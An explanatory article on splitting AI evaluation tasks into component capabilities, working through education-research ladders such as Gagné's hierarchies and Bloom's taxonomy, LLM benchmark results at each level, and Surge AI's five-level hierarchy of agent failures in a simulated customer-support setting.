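# Measuring component capabilities separately: hierarchical decomposition in AI evaluation

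## What it means to split a task into component capabilities

In AI evaluation, hierarchical decomposition means splitting a complex task into the abilities behind it, usually arranging those abilities in levels, and then testing or estimating each one. The purpose is to diagnose which abilities a system has and which it lacks. Most evaluations do not show this because they report an *aggregate score*, which is one number for performance on a whole task or benchmark, such as the share of items solved.

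A single success rate can hide large differences between types of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's coding agents (AI systems that write and run software on their own) finish the research tasks that staff give them. In October, the agents finished without human help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The estimates vary widely by type of work, with 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs a trained model and serves its answers to users. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the figures by type of work cover 1 August to 18 October, while the 46% covers only October and tasks of that length, so they are not a breakdown of the 46%. Still, a manager who knew only the 46% would probably trust the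 agents too little with monitoring and too much with serving code.

The overall rate also depends on the mix of tasks. The 46% was up from 23% in March, but OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise. If agents stayed at 79% on monitoring and 25% on serving code, the overall rate would be 52% with equal numbers of each job. It would rise to 65.5% with three monitoring jobs for every serving job, even though no agent had improved.

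Sorting results by type of work is only a start, because a task such as monitoring a training run itself draws on several abilities. A *component capability* is an ability that a larger task draws on and that an evaluator can measure apart from that task. A *composite task* requires two or more component capabilities used together. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that 61.2% define what they measure as a composite. "Agentic capabilities", for instance, include recognising what a user intends and producing output in a fixed structure. Bean and colleagues advise benchmark makers to measure such parts separately.

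In an *end-to-end test*, the system does the whole task unaided and is scored only on the outcome. An *isolated test* is designed so that success depends, as far as possible, on one component capability.

A hypothetical test has a hundred questions about a company's finances. To answer each one, a model has to find the right figures in a long annual report and then calculate with them.

| Model | End-to-end score | Finds the right figures | Calculates correctly when given the right figures |
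|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 100 |

A calculator would raise model A's score from 60 to 100, and a better search tool would raise model B's to 100, but neither tool would help the other model. A developer with only the end-to-end scores would have to guess which tool to buy.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Google DeepMind researchers Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose the same kind of profile for general intelligence. They list eight basic faculties, including perception, memory and reasoning, and two composite ones, problem solving and social cognition. They want to test each faculty with tasks that isolate it, and to score a system on each by the percentage of a sample of adults it outperforms. They do not offer this as a replacement for end-to-end testing. The profile helps explain a system's failures, but anyone who deploys the system for a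 particular job still has to test it on that job.

### Four meanings of "hierarchy"

After listing a task's components, evaluators tend to arrange them in levels. But "A is below B" can mean at least four different relations, and a ranking that is correct for one can be wrong for the others.

A may be a *prerequisite* of B, a capability without which nobody can perform or acquire B. Balancing is a prerequisite of cycling. It is not a kind of cycling, and it does not come first and then stop, since the rider balances all the way along. Nor is cycling clearly the harder of the two: a learner who can balance on a moving bicycle can more or less ride it. (A strict prerequisite does rule one thing out. If nobody can do B without A, then B cannot be easier than A. It may be no harder, though.)

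Task B may be harder than task A without A being a component of B. Proving a theorem in number theory is harder than naming the capital of Mongolia, but many mathematicians could do the proof and not name the city. Nobody has to recall the city before starting the proof, and naming capitals is not a kind of proving.

Capabilities can also be related by *sequence*, where a system does A before B during a task. For example, a coding agent repairs a fault and then writes a note describing the repair, which is easier. Repairing is not a kind of describing, and a system that cannot make the repair can still describe one that somebody else made.

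Finally, A may be a *kind* of B, as in a taxonomy. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) classifies mathematical abilities this way, with polynomials as a subcategory of algebra. Polynomials are not a prerequisite for algebra in general, because a model can solve algebra problems about matrices and fail those about polynomials. Algebra as a whole is also not necessarily harder than polynomials, and polynomials are not a step that a solver completes before starting algebra.

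The distinction matters when a system fails at A. If A is a prerequisite for B, the failure is evidence that the system cannot do B at all. If A only comes earlier in the sequence, the system may also fail at B in that run because it is working from bad input, but this is not evidence that it lacks the ability to do B. If A and B differ only in difficulty, the failure supports at most a guess about B. A failure on polynomials lowers a model's algebra score but is not evidence about how it handles matrices.

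### Ways of isolating a component

The simplest method is to test the component on its own, with items that require as little else as possible. In the finance example, these items could be sums. Bean and colleagues recommend something similar when a benchmark requires knowledge of the world but is not meant to measure it. The evaluator tests that knowledge directly, then adjusts the scores so that a model is not marked down on reasoning for lacking a fact.

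Standalone items may not test what the task requires. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good result would not predict performance on larger numbers. A single test of a component is also weak evidence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a capability as a construct, a theoretical quantity that, unlike height, nobody can measure directly. Several tests of the same component should therefore agree with one another, and the pattern of agreement should also distinguish that component from others.

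A second method starts the system partway through the task, with the earlier stages already done. The evaluator gives each model the right figures from the annual report and asks only for the calculation. Model A scores 60 and model B scores 100. This method uses the sums from the real task, whereas made-up sums might differ from them. But it requires a task with sequential stages, and the material the evaluator provides is probably tidier than anything the model would have produced itself.

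The evaluator can also have the system do the whole task but help it with everything except the component under test. GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, is a partial example. Its makers wanted to probe informal reasoning, so they gave their own model a calculator to keep arithmetic errors from lowering its score. Bean and colleagues would build this help into the benchmark by having the model answer with a mathematical expression and the scoring software calculate the result, so that every model received the same help. Even then, the score would still combine reading comprehension and logical reasoning. In the finance example, providing a calculator leaves only the search to test, and the scores reverse, with A scoring 100 and B scoring 60.

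Many AI products come with built-in tools, so an evaluator has to decide whether to test the model alone or with its tools. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, tools included, and they accept that the intelligence attributed to a model then depends on the software around it. If model A is weak at arithmetic but ships with a calculator, the product doesn't have that weakness, though the model still does. A component profile therefore means little without a list of the tools the system had.

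Many evaluators run the whole task end to end, read the failed runs, and sort each failure by its apparent cause, which takes less work than testing each component separately. This is worth doing, and Bean and colleagues recommend it as a check on whether models fail because they lack the target ability or for some unrelated reason. But it doesn't isolate any single component, because every run still mixes all of them, and an early failure hides what would have happened later.

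A third model in the finance example, C, finds the right figures for 60 questions, as B does. But C can do the sums for only those 60, unlike B, because the other 40 need harder arithmetic. Sorting the failed runs would give the same tally for both models, 40 failures at the search. Yet when the evaluator supplies the right figures, B scores 100 and C stays at 60. A developer who relied on the tally would buy a search tool for C that wouldn't raise its score.

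Sorting also requires judging why a model failed, and the runs may not show this. Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* that a model may fail a reasoning task because it reasons badly, because its memory or attention is limited, or because it cannot coordinate these capabilities.

Statistical methods can help estimate separate abilities from questions that need several at once. Zhang and colleagues tagged each question in three mathematics benchmarks with the abilities it needs, from a list of 35, and used 41 language models' right and wrong answers to estimate a 35-part profile for each model. The profiles predict success on held-out questions fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.89 within a benchmark and 0.77 to 0.86 across benchmarks (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The evidence that each number in a profile measures the specific ability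 it is assigned to is weaker. Zhang and colleagues checked each estimate against the models' accuracy on questions with that tag, but those questions usually need other abilities too, so models that are strong all round could produce a good match on every tag. The check also became unreliable for abilities with fewer than ten questions.

### Three assumptions

Isolated tests, however good, measure only the components they target. An evaluator needs a further assumption to draw a conclusion about the whole task or about untested components.

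The *necessity assumption* is the claim that a system lacking a component cannot do the whole task. It lets an evaluator infer inability from a single failed component without running the whole task, which may be expensive or dangerous. It also implies that a system that did the whole task must have every component. The assumption is false when a system can do the task without the component. A model that cannot calculate may find the answer already printed in the annual report, or remember it from training. A model may also have a component but fail the test for it. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks require specific output formats, which can be hard for models in themselves, so a model may do the sum correctly and still fail the arithmetic test. Burnell and colleagues hold a cautious version of the assumption. They expect a system with a significant weakness in any of their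 ten faculties to be unable to do *some* real-world tasks that most people can do.

The *composition assumption* is the converse, that a system with every component can do the whole task. It lets an evaluator infer that a system can do a task from its passing a test of each component. Much ordinary diagnosis also relies on this assumption, often without anyone noticing. An evaluator who sees a system fail a task can conclude that one of its components is weak only if having all the components is enough. If combining them is a further ability, the evaluator may look for a weak component that does not exist. Burnell and colleagues include composite faculties for roughly this reason, since they want to know how well a system can apply several faculties in unison.

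Even when the composition assumption holds for every question, component scores do not determine the end-to-end score. For example, a model might find the right figures for 80 out of 100 questions and be able to do the sums for 80. Its end-to-end score would be 80 if both weaknesses affect the same 20 questions, but 60 if they affect different questions.

The *order assumption* is the claim that systems acquire the lower levels of a hierarchy before the higher ones. It concerns the order of learning, not the order of steps within a task. It saves a lot of testing, because evaluators can credit a system that passes level four with levels one to three, and can skip level five for a system that fails level two. It also supports forecasts, because systems should acquire the next level up next. Of the four relations called hierarchies, only the prerequisite relation guarantees that a system acquires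 A no later than B. Difficulty makes that order likely, while sequence and family trees give no reason to expect it.

An *inversion* occurs when a system passes a higher level while failing a lower one, or acquires the higher level first. Fang and colleagues describe such a pattern, in which language models do well on difficult knowledge and multi-step reasoning but remain unreliable at counting and simple symbol manipulation. The studies they cite for the unreliability date from 2024, so these particular failures may be out of date, but inversions remain possible.

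Fang and colleagues' own taxonomy, published in July 2026, sorts 14 domains, with 91 subskills, into three layers. Perception, attention and memory form the bottom layer; language, reasoning, emotion and theory of mind (working out what others believe and want) form the middle one; and planning, moral reasoning and four other domains form the top. They assigned the layers by how early a capability develops in humans and whether another capability builds on it, giving more weight to the second criterion when the two disagreed. A hierarchy like this needs careful handling because its layers mix human development with something close to a prerequisite, while the subskills within each domain form a family tree.

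Fang and colleagues present the support relations as hypotheses. One capability can support another without being sufficient for it, and they state that their method of building the taxonomy does not independently validate its dependencies. The accompanying survey does not validate them either. It maps 15,934 research papers onto the 14 domains, which shows what researchers study, and study together, but it does not test whether a model needs one capability for another. Testing that would require training a model on a lower-layer capability and checking whether the higher one reliably improves, with matched tasks to rule out gains from a shared format or shared training data. Fang and colleagues leave those experiments to future work.

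## Skill ladders from education: an addition hierarchy and Bloom's taxonomy

Education researchers have built hierarchies like this since the 1960s, and they soon ran into the problem of checking whether one skill depends on another, which Fang and colleagues leave to future work. The American psychologist Robert Gagné gave them a method for building a *learning hierarchy*. The designer starts from a target skill and asks what a learner must already be able to do to learn it. The designer then asks the same question about each answer, until only skills that every learner already has are left.

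To learn sums like 35 + 25, a child must be able to add 5 and 5, add three tens and two tens, and exchange ten ones for one ten. The exchange makes no sense to a child who doesn't know that the 3 in 35 stands for thirty, so that knowledge goes below the exchange in the hierarchy. Gagné claimed that nobody acquires a higher skill without the lower one linked to it, and that having the lower skill makes the higher one easier to learn. A designer can be wrong about both for any link, so the hierarchy has to be checked against what learners can do.

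### Checking an order against test scores

One way to compare them came from the sociologist Louis Guttman in the 1940s. On a perfect *Guttman scale*, anyone who passes a question also passes every easier one, so the number of questions a pupil passes is enough to tell which ones they were. Real pupils don't fit perfectly. The analyst therefore predicts each pupil's results from the number of passes and counts every wrong prediction as an error. (Other ways of counting errors exist, but this one is simple.)

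| Pupil | Skill 1 (lowest) | Skill 2 | Skill 3 | Skill 4 (highest) | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | pass | pass | pass | pass | 0 |
| Ben | pass | pass | pass | fail | 0 |
| Cleo | pass | fail | pass | fail | 2 |
| Dev | pass | fail | fail | fail | 0 |
| Eli | fail | fail | fail | fail | 0 |

Cleo passed two skills, so the scale predicts that she passed skills 1 and 2. She passed skills 1 and 3, so the predictions for skills 2 and 3 are wrong. The *coefficient of reproducibility* is one minus the fraction of responses predicted wrongly. Here it is 1 − 2/20 = 0.90, the usual minimum for accepting a scale.

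A big enough difference in difficulty will make almost any two skills look like a ladder, so a high coefficient doesn't mean that one skill depends on the other. Suppose 95% of the pupils in a school can tie their shoelaces, 10% can read music, and the two abilities are unrelated. Only 5 pupils in a thousand would read music without being able to tie their laces. Those 5 produce 10 errors in 2,000 responses, so the coefficient is 0.995.

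### The addition study

Gagné and his collaborators used a different measure that compares two neighbouring levels at a time. Phillips and Kane (1974), in *On Validating Learning Hierarchies*, tested whether this measure could distinguish a sensible order from a shuffled one. They used Gagné's method to split whole-number addition into 33 levels and wrote three questions for each, 99 in all. For example, one level covers adding pairs of two-digit numbers that total less than 100 and require exchanging ones for a ten. A child passed a level by getting at least two of its three questions right.

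Form A of the test followed the logical order. Form B contained the same questions with the levels shuffled, though only within the lower half and within the upper half, so that weaker children wouldn't meet the hardest sums first. Children in grades 3 to 6 took the tests, 111 for each form. For every pair of neighbouring levels, Phillips and Kane then counted four groups:

- A: passed both levels
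- B: failed both levels
- C: failed the lower level but passed the higher one
- D: passed the lower level but failed the higher one

Gagné's statistic, the "proportion of positive transfer", is

P = (A + B) / (A + B + C)

and a value of about 0.90 or more counts as confirming the order. On the logically ordered form, P reached 0.90 for every pair except one, at 0.84, and averaged 0.97. On the shuffled form it reached 0.90 for all but three pairs, at 0.89, 0.84 and 0.78, and averaged 0.96. The two averages did not differ significantly at the 1% level. So the procedure had "validated" the designer's hierarchy and, apart from a couple of misplaced levels, a random one as well. The coefficient of reproducibility was not much help either, at 0.94 for the logical order and 0.91 for the shuffled one.

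An invented class of 100 pupils shows what goes wrong.

| | Pass the higher skill | Fail the higher skill |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the lower skill | 85 | 6 |
| Fail the lower skill | 4 | 5 |

In the assumed order, P is 90/94, or 0.957. If the analyst reverses the order, the denominator includes the 6 pupils instead of the 4, and P is 90/96, or 0.938. Both values exceed the 0.90 threshold, so by this test each skill is a prerequisite of the other.

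The 90 pupils who pass both skills or fail both count in favour of the hierarchy, but they would do so equally if its order were reversed. Only the other ten pupils provide evidence about the order. Six of them fit the assumed order and four contradict it, and ten fair coin flips would produce a split at least that favourable 38% of the time. It is much more worrying that four of the nine pupils who fail the lower skill pass the higher one. If the lower skill were a prerequisite, none of them should, apart from slips and lucky guesses.

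Phillips and Kane also think that pairs of levels a child has either fully mastered or not learned at all inflate P, and that analysts should leave them out. A child who can do all 33 levels will pass them in any order, even if each level is necessary for the next, so Phillips and Kane do not rule out a hierarchy in addition. They admit that a complete shuffle and a larger sample would have improved the experiment, and that children's answers partly reflect the order in which their schools taught the material.

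### Stricter tests of a prerequisite

An analyst who looks only at the pupils who contradict the hierarchy must still decide how many are enough to reject it. In 1973 Richard White and R. M. Clark proposed a *test of inclusion* for this, which requires at least two questions on each skill. If pupils often get one question on a skill right and the other wrong, slips and guesses are common, and a few pupils will wrongly appear to have the higher skill without the lower one. The test estimates how many such cases measurement error would produce and rejects the hierarchy if the observed number is significantly larger. P does not take measurement error into account, so it treats four such pupils in a hundred the same way whether the questions are reliable enough for that number to refute the hierarchy or not.

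But a hierarchy that passes this test may only reflect the order in which schools teach the skills. If every school teaches fractions before decimals, hardly any child will know decimals alone, even if children could have learned decimals first. A training experiment can settle whether the lower skill is a prerequisite. The experimenter finds learners who have neither skill, teaches the lower one to half of them, and gives everybody the same lessons on the higher one. If the lower skill is a prerequisite, the half that wasn't taught it should fail to learn the higher one. The experiment also tests Gagné's second claim, that the lower skill speeds up learning of the higher one.

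Such experiments take far longer than a written test. In a 1977 review, John Cotton, John Gallagher and Sandra Marshall found no published study that had properly tested the transfer claim, which Gagné had made about fifteen years earlier.

### Bloom's taxonomy

AI evaluators have often borrowed a different ladder, Bloom's taxonomy. The American educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom and his colleagues published it in 1956 to classify what teachers want students to be able to do. Its levels apply to any subject, whereas a learning hierarchy in Gagné's sense covers one skill, such as addition. The version now in general use is a 2001 revision. The definitions below largely follow the summary in *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026), with compound interest as the example.

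| Level | What the student does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Recalls or recognises knowledge | State the formula for compound interest |
| Understand | Works out and explains meaning | Explain why compound interest outgrows simple interest |
| Apply | Carries out a procedure | Work out what £1,000 becomes after five years at 4% |
| Analyze | Breaks material into parts and relates them | Separate the effect of fees from the effect of interest in a loan's cost |
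| Evaluate | Judges by criteria | Decide which of two loans suits a given borrower |
| Create | Combines elements into something new | Design a repayment plan |

Bloom's original version treated the levels as cumulative, so mastering each one required mastering those below it. But someone who has forgotten the compound interest formula can still get the right answer by adding 4% to the balance five times, and would then pass Apply while failing Remember.

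The evidence from human students is inconclusive. In the 1960s Russell Kropp and Howard Stoker gave high-school students passages to read and, to keep the subject constant, asked questions at all six levels about each passage. The scores only partly fitted the expected order. George Madaus and two colleagues reanalysed the data in 1973 and found that links between levels weakened once they allowed for general ability, so students who did well at one level did well at another partly because they were good students overall. Peter Hill and Barry McGaw reanalysed the same data in 1981 and found support for the ladder, but only after removing its bottom level. G. M. Seddon's 1978 review concluded that nobody had shown the claim that the levels form a ladder to be either true or false. The 2001 revision of the taxonomy relaxed that claim and let the categories overlap.

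A language model that does better at a high level than at a low one does not break a pattern that researchers have established in people.

### Language models on Bloom's levels

The strangest profile comes from *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 25 models, most of them small ones that anybody can download. Its benchmark, UPBench, has 405 questions, in a Chinese and a U.S. version, and covers every level except Create. The average scores were 89.6% on Remember, 55.3% on Understand, 76.2% on Apply, 81.8% on Analyze and 37.9% on Evaluate. If understanding were a prerequisite for analysis, the models should not have scored so much higher on Analyze than on Understand.

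Deng and colleagues think that planning concepts are hard to explain because they depend on particular laws and institutions, while analytical questions let a model assemble familiar arguments. The drop at Understand could also come from the question format, which differs at each level of UPBench. Remember questions have one correct option, Understand questions ask for all the correct statements in a list, and Analyze questions ask whether a claim is true. One of the Understand questions has four statements to judge. A model that judged each statement correctly 81.8% of the time, the average Analyze score, would get all four right only about 45% of the time, if its errors were independent and only a perfect answer counted. The actual Understand score of 55.3% is higher, so the format could account for the entire drop.

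The labels are doubtful too. One Evaluate question describes a city with several loosely connected centres and asks for the name of the theory, the "multiple nuclei model", which looks more like recall than judgement. Deng and colleagues report that the pattern survives when they control for experts' ratings of difficulty, but this helps only if the experts accounted for how each format affects a model's score. The dip is also much smaller for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best performer on the U.S. version, which scored 97.5% on Remember, 88.9% on Understand and 97.5% on Analyze.

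Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy*, held much more constant across levels. They took recommended practices from professional guidance on teaching, diet and caring for stroke patients, and had a language model write short scenarios in which somebody fails to follow one of them. In one teaching scenario, a lecturer asks 155 students for predictions and then can't keep track of them all. Every scenario comes with four multiple-choice questions, one for each level from Remember to Analyze, and the correct practice is the same in all four. The questions ask which practice the person violated, which practice explains the problem, which one to use next time, and which one fits best after weighing pros and cons.

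Eight models answered 2,400 questions in each field. Averaged over the models, the percentages of correct answers were as follows.

| Field | Remember | Understand | Apply | Analyze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 62 | 56 | 49 | 74 |
| Diet | 67 | 56 | 62 | 58 |
| Caregiving | 67 | 73 | 72 | 81 |

In teaching, Analyze was significantly easier than every other level, but in diet, Remember and Apply were both significantly easier than Analyze. The four questions are the same in both fields, so the levels do not have a single order of difficulty across subjects.

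Chen and colleagues also calculated how often models succeed at one level given their result at another. The rate was 0.87 to 1.00 when they succeeded at the other level and 0.00 to 0.34 when they failed. They conclude that models are consistent across levels, as human learners are, but do not climb the ladder step by step. The rates presumably compare success over larger groups of questions, because they cannot be rates for single questions. In teaching, the models got 74% of the Analyze questions right and 49% of the Apply questions, so at most about 65% of successes at Analyze could go with a success at Apply.

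More importantly, high agreement between levels is no evidence for an order, for the same reason that P was no evidence in the addition study. All four questions have the same scenario and the same answer, so a model will tend to get all four right or all four wrong, depending on whether it spots the neglected practice. Evidence for an order has to come from the cases where a model passes one level and fails another. On a strict ladder, a model that fails a higher level may well pass a lower one, but a model that fails a lower level never passes a higher one. Chen and colleagues found the opposite imbalance. Models were more likely to pass a higher level after failing a lower one than to pass a lower level after failing a higher one.

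Neither benchmark included the strongest models of 2026. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested some of that spring's frontier models on 1,854 questions that AI models wrote from textbooks on machine learning, corporate finance and personal finance. On Apply, Analyze, Evaluate and Create, in that order, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 84%, 86%, 87% and 91% in machine learning, and 84%, 78%, 82% and 82% in corporate finance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 86%, 90%, 96% and 93% in personal finance. None of these three sets of scores declines steadily from Apply to Create.

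The design makes a decline less likely, though. Islam and colleagues asked for hard questions at all four levels, which removes some of the difference in difficulty that a ladder would predict. They left out Remember and Understand because easy and medium questions in early trials were mostly straightforward, such as recalling definitions, and hardly separated the models. This is mild evidence that the lower levels are easier. Every question is multiple-choice, so even the Create questions only required models to choose an answer. Chen and colleagues dropped Evaluate and Create from their benchmark because they think multiple-choice questions can't assess them properly.

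*STEMVerse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the benchmark that comes closest to the traditional picture, in which each Bloom level is harder than the one below it. It contains 20,374 science and mathematics problems from existing benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned each problem to a Bloom level, and graduate students checked a tenth of the labels. The researchers tested small models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Scores were generally poor at Evaluate and Create, and one Qwen model's mathematics score fell from 54.3% on Apply to 34.0% on Analyze. But scores peaked at Understand, not at Remember, so the lowest level was not the easiest here either.

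Difficulty may account for that too. One of the Remember questions requires the Liénard–Wiechert potentials, which are formulas for the electromagnetic effects of a moving charge. Many people who can't write those down can explain why ice floats. If a level mixes obscure formulas with everyday facts, its average score depends on how many of each it includes.

### Whether the ladder has had a fair test

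A defender of Bloom's taxonomy can therefore reply that none of these results counts against it, because the questions are mislabeled or the levels differ in format and difficulty. On this view, an apparent inversion only shows that somebody wrote a hard Remember question and an easy Analyze question. This is mostly right about the four benchmarks. A fair test would need questions at two levels about the same material, in the same format, with the same odds of guessing correctly, and the lower task would have to be part of the higher one. None of the four benchmarks meets all of these conditions.

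There is some evidence that the labels mark a difference. Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, trained simple classifiers on the activations of several language models, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a question. The classifiers distinguished the Bloom levels with high accuracy. But questions at different levels also tend to use different verbs, such as "calculate" for Apply and "design" for Create, and the classifiers may be detecting little more than that. Being able to distinguish the levels also doesn't show that they form an order in which each is a prerequisite for the next.

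The defender's reply also leaves the order assumption with little practical use. Evaluators adopt it to skip tests, but they can't do that if the ladder holds only for perfectly labelled questions of matched difficulty and nobody has produced such questions. They have to rely on the labels that questions actually carry. Someone who stopped testing UPBench's models after their poor results on Understand would have expected them to fail Analyze, and would have been badly wrong.

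### Solving the hard problem and failing the easy one

An older benchmark, ConsisEval, avoids much of this dispute by building the order into each pair of questions. *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was made from 732 easy questions on mathematics, programming and following instructions. GPT-4 wrote harder versions, and human annotators picked the best and corrected them. Each hard question had to require all the steps or knowledge needed for the easy one, and more. In one pair, the easy question asks how many bedrooms two houses have if each has three. The hard one adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks for the number of windows.

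The *consistency score* is the probability that a model answers the easy question correctly, given that it has answered the harder partner correctly. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average, 92.2%, while the small Llama 2 7B averaged 65.5%. GPT-4 failed some easy questions whose harder partners it could solve because it used a number it didn't need, took Thursday's figure instead of Tuesday's, or started counting from day 1 instead of day 0.

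Such failures hardly show that GPT-4 lacked the easier skill. In mathematics it solved 96.2% of the easy questions overall, and 96.8% of those whose harder partners it had solved. Solving the hard question barely changed its chances of solving the easy one, as one would expect if the model has the skill and occasionally slips. Yang and colleagues put the human score at 100% in theory, leaving carelessness aside, but they tested no humans, and carelessness seems to explain most of GPT-4's failures. Llama 2 7B, by contrast, solved 34.3% of the easy mathematics questions overall and only 57.9% of those whose harder partners it had solved, so its successes on hard questions were a poor guide to what it could do reliably.

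These numbers are for models from 2024. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) still calls the inconsistency fundamental, but it cites earlier studies for this, and its own experiments are about how models represent difficulty. When the researchers pushed the activations of a small mathematics model in the direction associated with easy problems, its answers became shorter and more accurate because fewer of them turned into repetitive nonsense. Some failures on easy problems may therefore come from how a model approaches them rather than from a missing skill.

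## Surge AI's five levels of agent ability, read from failures in customer support

Bloom and his colleagues wrote down their levels first, and AI researchers sorted questions into them decades later. Researchers at Surge AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data, instead built their hierarchy from the failures they saw when AI agents attempted office work. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) arranges agents' abilities in five levels: tool use, planning, adaptability, groundedness and common-sense reasoning.

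The agents worked in customer support at CoreCraft, a fictional online retailer of computer parts, which keeps records of customers, orders, products and support tickets. To search or change the records, an agent has to choose a tool, which is a software function, and fill in its named fields, called arguments. A simulated workplace like this is called a *reinforcement learning environment* because developers can also train a model in it by rewarding successful runs. Surge AI advertises such environments for sale in *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf*, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models have gaps that training could close.

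People with customer-support experience wrote the 150 tasks. An easy task is to count the refunds in July 2025, while a harder one is to explain why a customer's order triggers compatibility warnings and find the cheapest fix. Models could make unlimited tool calls before answering, and another language model then graded the result against a rubric, a list of criteria that people had written for the task.

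Ritchie and colleagues tested twelve models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, GPT-5 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5 Pro, Amazon's Nova 2 Pro and Nova 1 Pro, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Turbo, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and Mistral Medium 3.1. GPT-5.2 did best, completing 61% of the tasks. GPT-5 completed 57%, Gemini 3 Pro 40%, Nova 2 Pro 27% and Nova 1 Pro 4%.

### The levels and a failure at each

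| Level | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
| 1. Tool use | Call tools with the right arguments and make use of what they return |
| 2. Planning and goal formation | Break a task into smaller goals and carry out a plan with several steps |
| 3. Adaptability | Notice that an approach has failed and change it |
| 4. Groundedness | Keep to the facts of the situation, without inventing any or losing track |
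| 5. Common-sense reasoning | Draw sensible conclusions that the instructions don't spell out |

Nova 1 Pro failed at tool use when asked to find customers in the gold or platinum loyalty tier with outstanding high-priority tickets. It searched the tickets with "gold" as the customer ID, although the customer search has an argument for the loyalty tier.

The planning failure came in a product recall, where the agent had to list the customers who had ordered a certain motherboard in August 2025. The order search required a product ID, so the agent first had to look up the ID with the product search. Nova 1 Pro and Mistral Medium skipped that step and entered the motherboard's name as its ID.

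In both failures, Nova skipped the search that would have given it the right ID and put some other word in the ID field. Ritchie and colleagues classify one as a tool use failure and the other as a planning failure, but the labels would still look reasonable if they were swapped. The number of failures counted at each of the bottom two levels therefore depends on who classifies them.

Adaptability is easier to recognise. A customer asked about two graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", a brand that the database spells "VortexLabs". Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-Max and a smaller Gemini model searched for the name with the space, found nothing and reported that CoreCraft didn't carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the same empty result but then searched by product name.

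Kimi K2 Turbo failed at groundedness. Its instructions gave the current date as 15 September 2025, and the task was to find orders from the last week of August 2025. Kimi searched August 2024 but gave the year as 2025 in its answer.

In the common sense example, GPT-5 had to find tickets filed under "other" that belonged under "returns". In one ticket, a parent wanted a refund because their son had used their card without permission, and mentioned that the package had arrived a few hours earlier. A refund could mean a cancellation or a return, but a delivered order can't be cancelled, so the ticket belonged under "returns". GPT-5 retrieved the ticket but left it off the list.

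### Inferring an order from first failures

Ritchie and colleagues sorted failed runs of whole tasks by type of failure and compared weaker models with stronger ones, rather than testing any of the five levels in isolation. The weaker models failed mostly at tool use and planning, the stronger ones failed mostly at groundedness and common sense, and those in the middle failed at all levels. The researchers describe this pattern in words and leave the counts for each level to future work.

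According to Surge AI, weak models rarely failed for lack of common sense because they had already failed at a lower level. That is probably right, but it undermines the ordering of the levels. If a run goes wrong before the agent needs common sense, the run provides no evidence about the agent's common sense.

A small calculation shows how misleading this can be. Suppose every task requires five equally hard abilities, one after another, and a run ends at its first failure. A model that passes each step with probability p fails at step k with probability p^(k−1) × (1 − p), and it fails somewhere with probability 1 − p^5. The share of its failures that fall on the first two steps is then

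(1 − p^2) / (1 − p^5)

which is 69% for a weak model with p = 0.6 and 43% for a strong one with p = 0.95.

| Share of failed runs that end at | Weak model (p = 0.6) | Strong model (p = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Ability 1 | 43% | 22% |
| Ability 2 | 26% | 21% |
| Ability 3 | 16% | 20% |
| Ability 4 | 9% | 19% |
| Ability 5 | 6% | 18% |

The weak model is exactly as good at the fifth ability as at the first, but someone who read its failed runs would conclude that it had not mastered the fundamentals. If the tasks required the same abilities in reverse order, its failures would cluster at the advanced abilities instead, and it would seem to have mastered the fundamentals.

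Real runs don't always follow the order of the levels. Agents use tools throughout a task, and they can recover from some errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once searched for a customer under an email address it had made up, found nothing and recovered. Agents can also need common sense at the start, to understand the request. One customer asked for the best graphics card under $900 and added, "My name under my account should be set to Sarah Kim." She was only saying who she was, but GPT-5 took this as a request to rename the account. Still, in many of the tasks the higher levels depend on the lower ones, because an agent has to retrieve a ticket before it can interpret it.

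The calculation explains only the pattern in the weak models' failures. With five equally hard abilities, even a nearly perfect model would spread its failures evenly, so the top two levels would never account for more than 40% of them. If the strong models' failures really concentrate there, that concentration must have another explanation.

The top levels may simply be harder for these models. A model that passes each of the first three steps 99% of the time and each of the last two 90% of the time would have 86% of its failures at the last two. This would tell us about the difficulty of the levels, but it wouldn't show that a model has to acquire tool use before common sense.

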